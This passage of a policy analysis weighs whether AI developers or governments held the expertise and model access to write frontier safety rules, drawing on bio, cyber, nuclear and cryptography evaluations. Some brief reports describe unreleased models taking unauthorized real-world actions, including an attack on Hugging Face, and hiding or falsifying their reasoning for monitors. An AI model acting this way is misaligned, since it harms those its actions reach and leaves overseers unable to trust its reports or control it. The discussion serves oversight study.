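The institute probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to get their best performance. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, and it warns against applying either outside cybersecurity. The results also do not predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

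Models can also improve a lot in a few months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead could complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above this trend.

The lag between closed and open-weight models understates developers' head start in one respect. UK AISI counted from the day a closed model was released, but its developer had access before then. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months between training and release. If a developer waited that long today, outsiders relying on open-weight models would be 11 to 14 months behind. For work that only requires querying a model, the lag overstates the head start, because anyone can query a closed model from the day of its release.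 The lag also measures what models can do, not what people know about them. Researchers can experiment on GLM-5.2 to learn what a model at that level makes possible, but not whether a closed model's safeguards work.

The figures also cover 2025 and 2026, not 2023, when developers wrote the first rules. In a broader comparison based on external data, AISI estimated the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, after it had narrowed for two years. Outsiders were therefore probably further behind in 2023, which supports the claim that developers had a head start. But a delay of about a year can't explain why governments would go without rules for longer, especially if the rules concern abilities rather than particular models.

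### Models that stay inside the company

All of these estimates assume that developers eventually release their best models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic was using Model 2 heavily inside the company for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. The model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the company's previous big advance. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release.

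By November the gap was much larger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

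Fortune (2026) reported in September that models Anthropic and OpenAI were still testing internally had already taken unauthorized actions in the real world, including the attack on Hugging Face. A test shortly before release would come too late to prevent such an incident, and a model with no release date might never undergo one.

Keeping models internal also removes the other ways for outsiders to learn about them. Nobody can repeat the MIT or RAND studies on a model without a public interface, and UK AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones covers only closed models that have been released. Apart from the institutes and external evaluators that a developer admits, outsiders rely on company reports, leaks, accidents and published achievements. They know, for example, that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis,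 but although the proof reveals a lot about the model's reasoning, it gives them almost no information about whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

Developers' control over access therefore gives them a greater advantage in late 2026 than the open-weight lag suggests, but it may not give them as much knowledge as they need. Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely, or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. A developer can run any test on such a model and still not know whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because it held back.

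## Biological and cyber knowledge bought from outside experts

Even a developer with sole access to a model needs someone who can judge whether the model's advice on building a weapon would work. In biology, developers got much of this knowledge by hiring outside experts, which contradicts the expertise explanation's assumption that only developers had it.

### From an expert's knowledge to a threshold

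For its first project on biological weapons, Anthropic approached Gryphon Scientific, a firm whose staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. Gryphon's executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the firm had worked with AI developers since February of that year (*Written Statement*, 2023).

Gryphon's specialists reviewed the stages of developing a weapon, identified the critical gaps in knowledge that someone would have to fill, and turned these into several dozen questions. They asked each question at least ten times because a model's answers can vary. The models got almost every question right at least sometimes, and a few critical ones nearly always.

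Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) describes what was probably the same project from the developer's perspective. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning the model and designing tests. They first defined which information is dangerous and how someone would combine it to do harm. They used a secure interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools.

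They also had to decide how reliable a model must be before it is dangerous, because an attack takes many steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time and the user can't spot its mistakes, it will get all ten right only about once in a thousand attempts, so a single alarming answer is little evidence that the model is dangerous.

The developer can then turn the experts' questions into automated tests and repeat them on each new model. It compares the model's scores with those of human experts, or runs a supervised trial to see whether people with the model do better than people without it. Finally, it decides what result is too dangerous.

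Anthropic's first policy took effect about two months after the company described this project, so the people who wrote it could draw on the biologists' findings. This fits the idea that knowledge of the threats helped produce the rules. But others could hire the same experts, and Anthropic pointed to "a wealth of expertise within national security communities".

### What OpenAI paid for

OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. Each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those who spoke to the Financial Times earned about $100 an hour. Fifty experts working on those terms would have earned $50,000 to $200,000 in total. Andrew White, the chemical engineer who used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent, was one of the paid testers, according to the University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023).

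Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about 10 hours testing GPT-4, mostly using a version without safety training. She examined how it might help with disinformation, hacking and the corruption of military data. Kahn told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that she "didn't think it was that scary" and saw the testing as exploratory. Gaulkin (2023) reported in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* that the other testers included specialists in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads.

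OpenAI chose the experts, and it acknowledged that its choices affected which risks they looked for. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the selection probably favored dangers that academics and AI companies already worried about. A government that picked its own specialists might have tested for different risks.

OpenAI's next large project, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), measured uplift directly. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours to answer five questions about different stages of creating a biological threat.

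Gryphon wrote the questions and the marking scheme, and its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Gryphon also trained the participants to handle sensitive information. OpenAI supplied the model and wrote the training on how to use it. Casagrande is a co-author.

On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. The experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of removing safeguards.

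Neither increase was statistically significant. OpenAI held each comparison to a stricter standard because it made many of them, which raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. It noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. The stricter standard makes false alarms less likely, but OpenAI acknowledged that missing a real danger could do much more harm than a false alarm.

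Even a clear result would not have shown OpenAI where to set its threshold. The company treated a score of 8 out of 10 as grounds for increased concern, but conceded that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. OpenAI published the trial on January 31, 2024, six weeks after the test version of its Preparedness Framework. Its staff may have seen early results before releasing the framework, but the company published its rules before it knew how to interpret this kind of measurement.

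### Larger trials and newer models

These early projects tested models that are now several generations old, and only tested knowledge on paper. In March 2025, Anthropic reported small controlled studies in which its latest model helped novices somewhat, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

The largest public trial in a laboratory followed that summer. Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, ran the eight-week trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Without instructions or help from staff, participants attempted basic tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 153, 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched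 off, and 76 had only the internet.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that fell just short of significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

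The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They estimated, in an analysis of all the tasks combined that they chose afterwards, that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the results are compatible with no effect or a substantial one.

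Novices did much better in a trial of digital tasks, which also used models from around mid-2025. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI systems, reported that novices with models beat an internet-only group on nearly all tasks and sometimes beat experts. Almost 90% said the models' safeguards had not meaningfully hindered them. The two trials' results probably differ because a novice can copy a correct answer more easily than a laboratory technique.

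Newer models may have narrowed that gap. Anthropic now says that Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, could significantly help a malicious actor in biology. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one later model with different safeguards. In their *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The Active Site results are too old to confirm or refute either judgment.

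Finding people who could run such a trial well was a bigger obstacle than money or early access. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the researchers put the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. That is less than 2% of the £100 million that Sunak had put into Britain's AI taskforce by October 2023. The trial took a team of four more than a year. The researcher suggested that AI companies could pool money for future trials or that government AI safety institutes could run them.

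Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. A trial this slow can't determine whether a particular model should be released, even if the developer runs it. Having to wait for the public release is therefore much less of a disadvantage for a government in this kind of research than in short tests. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of which biology questions models refuse, concludes that trials with people are too slow and expensive to replace tests of the models themselves.

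### SecureBio's virology test

One of the best-known of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, also came from outside the companies. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, built it from 322 questions about practical laboratory work. Many concern problems that virologists learn to solve through experience, and some require looking at images. According to the account published by METR, the test cost an estimated $400,000.

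By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of questions in their own specialties. In April 2026, SecureBio gave the test to GPT-5.5 before its release. The model scored 52%, higher than any human expert had.

A test like this is most useful while models score below the experts, because a developer can then argue that a model lacks important knowledge. Once a model outscores all the experts, the comparison no longer shows how much danger each improvement adds. SecureBio has also written 96 questions on biology that only a handful of leading specialists know, but GPT-5.5 beat the human experts on those too. Developers therefore have to keep buying new tests or writing their own. SecureBio's AI team tripled during 2025 (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *SecureBio AI*), so developers were not the only employers attracting people to this work.

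SecureBio's examination of GPT-5.5 shows how much outsiders depend on the developer. SecureBio had access for one week. Three of its scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory work in virology and microbiology, spent a total of about 22 hours talking to pre-release versions. OpenAI had switched off the external filters on biological content, but the model still refused many requests, so SecureBio could not determine the extent of GPT-5.5's knowledge in two of the scientists' fields and could draw few conclusions from a set of protein-design tasks.

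SecureBio also helped write a standard for how developers should report chemical and biological evaluations, including what they tested and how the results affected their decisions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) also had contributors from METR, GovAI and Stanford University, among others. The standard is voluntary and doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, but it shows that people outside the developers could write detailed technical rules in this field.

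### Cybersecurity contractors

A model can attempt a cyberattack itself on a computer that the testers control, so cyber tests usually don't need a supervised trial with novices. Specialists choose realistic targets and define what counts as success, and a program can often check the result.

Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's hardest set of challenges uses current software and hardware. The testers plant no flaws and give the model only an objective, such as gaining control of a system. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the highest category, called Elite. It also found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products.

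In another set of tests, models had to plan and carry out a complete attack and recover from mistakes. Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27%, and it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not observe successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own expert-led sessions did produce such attacks, which matters because OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns well-defended systems. A government that had seen only Irregular's results would have known that Astra was dangerous but might have doubted that it was Critical. OpenAI therefore knew more about Astra than Irregular, one of its contractors, did, which gives the expertise explanation some support.

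Developers have built up their own teams but still use outside testers. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but it says that external evaluators' findings contribute to its risk judgments and release decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes work with Gray Swan, a firm that tests whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards or hijack it with instructions hidden in the material it processes.

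Governments had plenty of knowledge about hacking. In one of its own tests, for example, UK AISI compared open-weight and closed models on a simulated company network.

### Whether governments could have hired the same people

American legislators had access to Gryphon's expertise by December 2023, when Casagrande described it to the Senate forum. He said that models might give real help to an attacker within a year. He also gave a preliminary account of the RAND study, in which teams with chatbots planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams without them. RAND's published report found no significant difference in the overall viability of the plans, so legislators would have needed someone to check the experts' claims as well as the companies'.

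The US government later made an arrangement with Scale AI similar to those developers had made with Gryphon. In February 2025, Scale and CAISI agreed to develop tests together. The first, DualChem, came out in October 2026 and has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level training checked them. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. On average, they answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best model scored about 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use.

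The government chose chemistry as the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that his company knew how to build evaluations, while the government contributed expertise on the risks. Fenkell has an interest in praising a partner that might give Scale more work. But if he is right, some of the knowledge about the risks came from the government, which needed outside help mainly to turn it into a test.

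DualChem weakens the claim that only developers could produce such tests, but it doesn't show that a government could have produced them in 2023, before CAISI existed. DualChem also took about 20 months from the agreement to the published test, whereas Anthropic's first biology project took six months and produced automated tests the company could use immediately.

Anthropic had an advantage partly because its experts could work with an unreleased model. Gryphon also needed the developers' help to find out how quickly the danger was growing. It compared current models with versions that simulated the abilities of models from several months or a year earlier, asking them more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The simulated older models did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that if Gryphon had done its study a year earlier, it would probably have judged the risk low. An expert on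 biological weapons without access to current models could easily have made the same mistake.

However, governments could have done much of the preparation without any model. Specialists can list the difficult steps in an attack and write questions about them from what they already know. The internet-only half of a trial doesn't need a model either. The Active Site researcher considered that half valuable because experts had disagreed about how much novices could do unaided. The other half used models that were already public or were released during the trial, although switching off the filters probably required the developers' cooperation.

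A government would also have needed people who knew how to get the best performance from a model. Anthropic found that weapons specialists and language-model specialists had to work together for more than 100 hours to understand what a model could do. OpenAI had to teach the biologists in its trial how to prompt GPT-4. Gryphon could not have supplied all of this knowledge, which in 2023 was probably easier to find inside a developer than anywhere else.

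These difficulties support the head-start claim much more than the necessity claim, because a government could have hired biologists to define the dangerous abilities and left the developers to supply the models and the skill in using them.

Hired experts shaped the tests, but the developers kept control of the thresholds. In a 2025 job advertisement, for example, Anthropic sought someone to work with external partners on new biological evaluations, and to study biosecurity research in order to "establish thresholds of concern" in-house. Biologists could estimate how much easier a model makes an attack, but they had no authority to decide how much help is acceptable or how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Developers made those decisions because they owned the models and no law gave that role to anyone else.

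## Nuclear and radiological knowledge held by the state

Developers could hire virologists because most of what virologists know is legal to share. Detailed knowledge of nuclear weapons design is mostly secret under US law, so the government held the knowledge needed to assess the threat, and developers could not get it just by hiring experts.

### Why a company cannot write the tests alone

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons is secret unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the rule applies no matter who produces it. Only people with a security clearance and a job that requires the information may see it, and former staff of the weapons laboratories must keep it secret for life.

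In 1979, the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The author had no clearance and had pieced the article together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. A chatbot could in principle also produce secret information by combining public facts.

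Someone writing a biology test for a model can start with the steps where people most often fail and then write down the correct answers. For nuclear weapons, both the steps and the answers may be secret. Grading is just as difficult, because an employee without a clearance may be unable to tell whether a plausible answer is right, and an expert who confirmed it could reveal a secret. Even a list of questions might show an attacker which details matter.

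Anthropic did not run its own nuclear or radiological evaluations of Claude Opus 4, according to the model's system card, a May 2025 document describing its safety tests. It relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to prevent the spread of such weapons. To protect secrets, the NNSA gave Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance".

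Apart from secrecy, a developer may leave a field to the government partly because it would rather spend its staff's time on other work. Anthropic also ran no specific chemical evaluations, because it was giving priority to biology, and instead drew on analysis by the British and American government institutes.

### From secret testing to a classifier

Anthropic and the NNSA formed their partnership in February 2024, and the agency's staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet that April. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, published that November. They worked in a Top Secret computing environment that Anthropic set up through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment. The company did not publish the findings.

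Anthropic and the NNSA both credited the government with knowledge of the threats. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, told Axios that the government had "unique expertise" for evaluating certain risks, and the NNSA's Wendin Smith made a similar claim for the agency. Both had reasons to praise the arrangement. A week earlier, Anthropic had launched a partnership to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies, so experience with secret systems was also commercially useful to it.

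After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that help distinguish conversations about building a weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

The two sides then had to test the classifier, but the NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. They settled on synthetic prompts, which Anthropic generated from examples the NNSA supplied. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated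 the process.

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it was already using it to monitor a percentage of Claude's traffic.

### What 96% accuracy means

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were exactly 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

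The accuracy figure depends on the mix of prompts. On real traffic, where almost every conversation is harmless, a classifier that never flagged anything would be more than 99% accurate but would miss every dangerous conversation. The rates of missed dangers and false alarms are more informative.

Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in this test.

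Even a much lower rate could cause problems if harmful conversations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of a million conversations with Claude about nuclear topics are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of them. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flagged conversations that are harmful |
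|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.6% | 36,000 | 0.3% |

The published test results are consistent with every row, but only barely with the last. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 0.01%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 30,000 harmless prompts and get no false alarms.

The classifier raised some false alarms once it was monitoring real users. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic's second step automatically summarizes several flagged conversations together, and this extra context showed that these ones were harmless. If such a step removed 99% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, the 10,000 false alarms in the table would fall to 100, and about half of the remaining conversations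 would be harmful. Anthropic's announcement gives no false-alarm rate for live traffic, with or without this step.

Less is known about the dangers the classifier misses. It caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running, but their prompts were deliberately alarming. A person seeking a weapon would probably try to sound like a student or a reactor engineer. The synthetic prompts also came from the NNSA's examples, so the test mainly measured how well the classifier had learned what the NNSA was looking for. The test could not show whether the list of indicators was complete, and Anthropic's staff were poorly placed to judge that.

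### Doubts about the danger

The classifier can reduce the risk of nuclear proliferation only if a chatbot could increase that risk. The main reason to doubt that it could is that a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and almost no one except states can manage the industrial effort of producing either. Designing a bomb may be easier than the secrecy suggests. In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment in which a few young physicists without access to secret information tried to design one. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. Another reason for doubt is that a model trained only on public text can't reproduce secrets that the text doesn't contain.

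The best counterargument is that a model might make expertise much less scarce. Livermore's physicists had doctorates and took about three years. A less skilled team with a good model might need less time. A model could also help a state with the industrial work, or help a group build a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and needs no bomb fuel.

The NNSA's findings might show which side is right, but they remain secret. Smith told Axios that testing was a "national security imperative", which shows that the agency took the possibility seriously but not that it found a danger.

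This uncertainty also limits what we can learn from the case about whether expertise explains why developers wrote their own rules. If the NNSA found little danger, it had little reason to ask for a binding rule, however much it knew about weapons or models.

### What happened after 2025

Anthropic offered to share its method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily use the tool. The major developers had already received SecureBio's virology test through the Forum. But it is unclear whether any other developer has adopted the nuclear classifier or made a similar arrangement with the NNSA.

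It is also unclear how much of the NNSA's work with Anthropic continued into 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic's capability threshold for weapons covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By September 2026, the thresholds it applied to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covered only chemical and biological weapons, and the table of contents of their system card listed no section on nuclear risk. Anthropic can change its published thresholds without the NNSA's consent. It had never published the NNSA's results, so these omissions don't show that the testing stopped.

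### Who wrote which part

The 2025 threshold was a single sentence covering all four kinds of weapon. A model reached it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic could write that sentence without knowing weapons secrets or testing models' nuclear knowledge itself, but it needed the NNSA to find out whether a model had reached the threshold. This is evidence against the necessity claim, at least for the wording of thresholds, although a threshold is of little use until someone can test for it.

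The NNSA held the threat knowledge and wrote the list of indicators, so it shaped the safeguard heavily, as the expertise explanation would predict. By April 2024 the agency had all three inputs: a model, staff to test it and the threat knowledge, though it probably still relied on Anthropic for some of the skill in using the model. Anthropic still set the threshold, built the classifier and chose how much of its traffic to monitor.

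Anthropic operated the classifier partly because it has to read users' conversations on the company's systems as they happen, which the NNSA could not have done without Anthropic's cooperation or a law. Control of the product therefore explains Anthropic's role as operator better than knowledge of the threat does.

There was no government rule, although officials could have sought one requiring every developer to screen for the NNSA's indicators, and could have written it without operating any model. In October 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings, but it applied only to the government, and Anthropic's part remained voluntary. Officials may have lacked legal authority, preferred cooperation or judged the danger to be small, and any of these could explain the absence of a rule even if they had enough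 expertise to write one.

The case provides less evidence about the head-start claim. The partnership began five months after Anthropic's first policy took effect, so we can't tell from it what the NNSA would have written with earlier access to models.

### The cryptography pause

The US government went further in 2026, when AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The agency involved was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes. It is separate from the NNSA.

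According to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI had each discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. The two companies made these discoveries independently, during tests of models they had not released. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

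The statement mentions no pause in research, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked for one and that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. But in a Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), sources said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused at the NSA's request, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's since November.

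The NSA had also sent the companies proposed rules, according to the same sources. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the companies would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses, and the NSA might see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether the government meant these as formal requirements or who would enforce them.

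Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the government's authority here, calling encryption "a little bit of special case" because of the government's strong interest in it. But Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research anyway. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to see their own work if the government classified it. That would apply something like the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons to a branch of mathematics.

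Urgency explains this episode better than expertise does. An agency with deep knowledge of codes proposed detailed rules within months of learning what the models could do. The NNSA had comparable knowledge of nuclear weapons, but a year of testing led only to a voluntary classifier, so expertise can't account for the difference. The codes case was more urgent because the models had found real weaknesses in systems that people were using, whereas the NNSA has never said publicly that a model posed a nuclear danger.

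The government may also have made more of the rules than published documents show. VandeHei reported that the NSA had scrutinized and sometimes slowed unreleased models, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, counting only published frameworks and laws overstates how much of the rule-writing developers did by late 2026, though his report is not evidence about 2023.

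The NSA still depended on Anthropic and OpenAI to tell it about the weaknesses, which unreleased models had found. This supports the access part of the expertise explanation. The proposed first look would make the NSA less dependent on the companies.

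## Staff, pay and computing power in government and in the companies

The NSA already employed codebreakers when AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography. In 2023, governments had few people with comparable expertise in frontier AI in general. A shortage of officials who could test a model might explain why developers wrote the rules, but a government can also lack testers because it decided not to pay for them.

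### One researcher in a department of 1,500

When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived in June 2023 to lead Britain's new AI taskforce, the department that housed it had only one frontier AI researcher among about 1,500 civil servants. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April and had three years' experience in the field. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published these figures on September 7 in its first progress report, 12 days before Anthropic's first policy took effect.

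In the report, Hogarth quoted Schmidt's claim that no one in government could get it right, and replied that this "cannot be true" if society is to cope with such rapid progress. His reply gives a government a reason to hire experts, but it doesn't show that Britain had them, and his own count for June supported Schmidt's claim.

Within 11 weeks, the taskforce had hired researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and several nonprofits, with more than 50 years of frontier experience between them. That total could describe a small team, such as ten people with just over five years each. A parliamentary answer from around that time, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, gave the number of researchers as 14. By May 2024 there were more than 30, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

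The United States put its own institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In March 2024, The Washington Post reported that NIST's campuses had black mold, leaks, floods, repeated blackouts, unreliable internet and minimal staff, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Post drew on more than a dozen current and former employees, officials and others. Taylor (2024), in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*, reported that NIST froze hiring and took on fewer students and postdocs after Congress cut its 2024 budget.

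These accounts date from several months after the first frameworks, but buildings decay slowly, so conditions in 2023 were probably similar. Neither government had the staff in the summer of 2023 to run the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI had already run, which supports the claim that developers had a head start.

### Staff and money in 2026

The AI Security Institute now lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, gives a slightly lower figure of roughly 100 employees in total. Employees other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many employees turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies.

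CAISI is much smaller. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts its actual budget at about $15 million because CAISI also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund.

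Published comparisons with Britain differ because of the loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) includes the loan and finds that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, excludes the loan and puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's.

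The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, had more than 140 staff in 2026. Over 40 of them, most with technical backgrounds, worked in its safety unit, according to the European Commission's answer to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. By August, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employed 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

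The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units in 2027, but not all of the new staff will test models. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) also invites lawyers, paralegals and operations staff to apply. The contracts last one year at first and six at most, and the posts depend on a budget that the EU has not yet agreed.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which gives an idea of the computing power available inside a developer. The figure covers researchers in general, most of whom probably do not test models for danger.

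| | Technical staff | Top pay | Annual budget | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 (2026) | £145,000, or about $195,000, excluding senior leaders (May 2026) | £66 million, or about $88 million (2026) | Priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing (2026) |
| CAISI | Total staff less than a third of UK AISI's (July 2026) | $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale (2025) | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan (fiscal 2026) | — |
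| EU AI Office's safety unit | Most of a staff of over 40 (2026) | — | — | — |
| Developers' evaluation teams | — | Multimillion-dollar packages, for AI companies in general (May 2026) | — | $2,400 of AI a day for OpenAI's median researcher (November 2026) |

The dashes mark gaps in the comparison and don't mean that the organizations keep these figures secret.

UK AISI's computing power is also less useful for testing than readers might expect from the £1.5 billion figure, which is the value of shared national facilities, not a yearly allowance. The institute can run open-weight models on these facilities, but to test a closed model it normally needs the developer to provide enough computing capacity.

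### What CAISI's budget would buy at OpenAI

A researcher who uses $2,400 of AI a day, 250 days a year, uses $600,000 a year. CAISI's $10 million would pay for the AI use of about 17 median OpenAI researchers, with nothing left for salaries. With the loan included, CAISI could pay for 25. UK AISI's whole budget would pay for about 147.

This calculation assumes that the median researcher's use stays the same all year and that everyone pays list prices. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, and a developer that wants CAISI to test its model may charge little or nothing. The comparison therefore shows how small CAISI is next to one company's research, but not how its testers compare with OpenAI's.

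It will also soon be out of date. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) measures the growth in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. If all their AI use grew that fast, CAISI's allocation would cover only about four researchers two months later.

Even CAISI's supporters have planned for modest amounts of computing power. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it. It sets the computing budget at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, which works out at about $5.7 million. Nine or ten median OpenAI researchers would use that much in a year at list prices.

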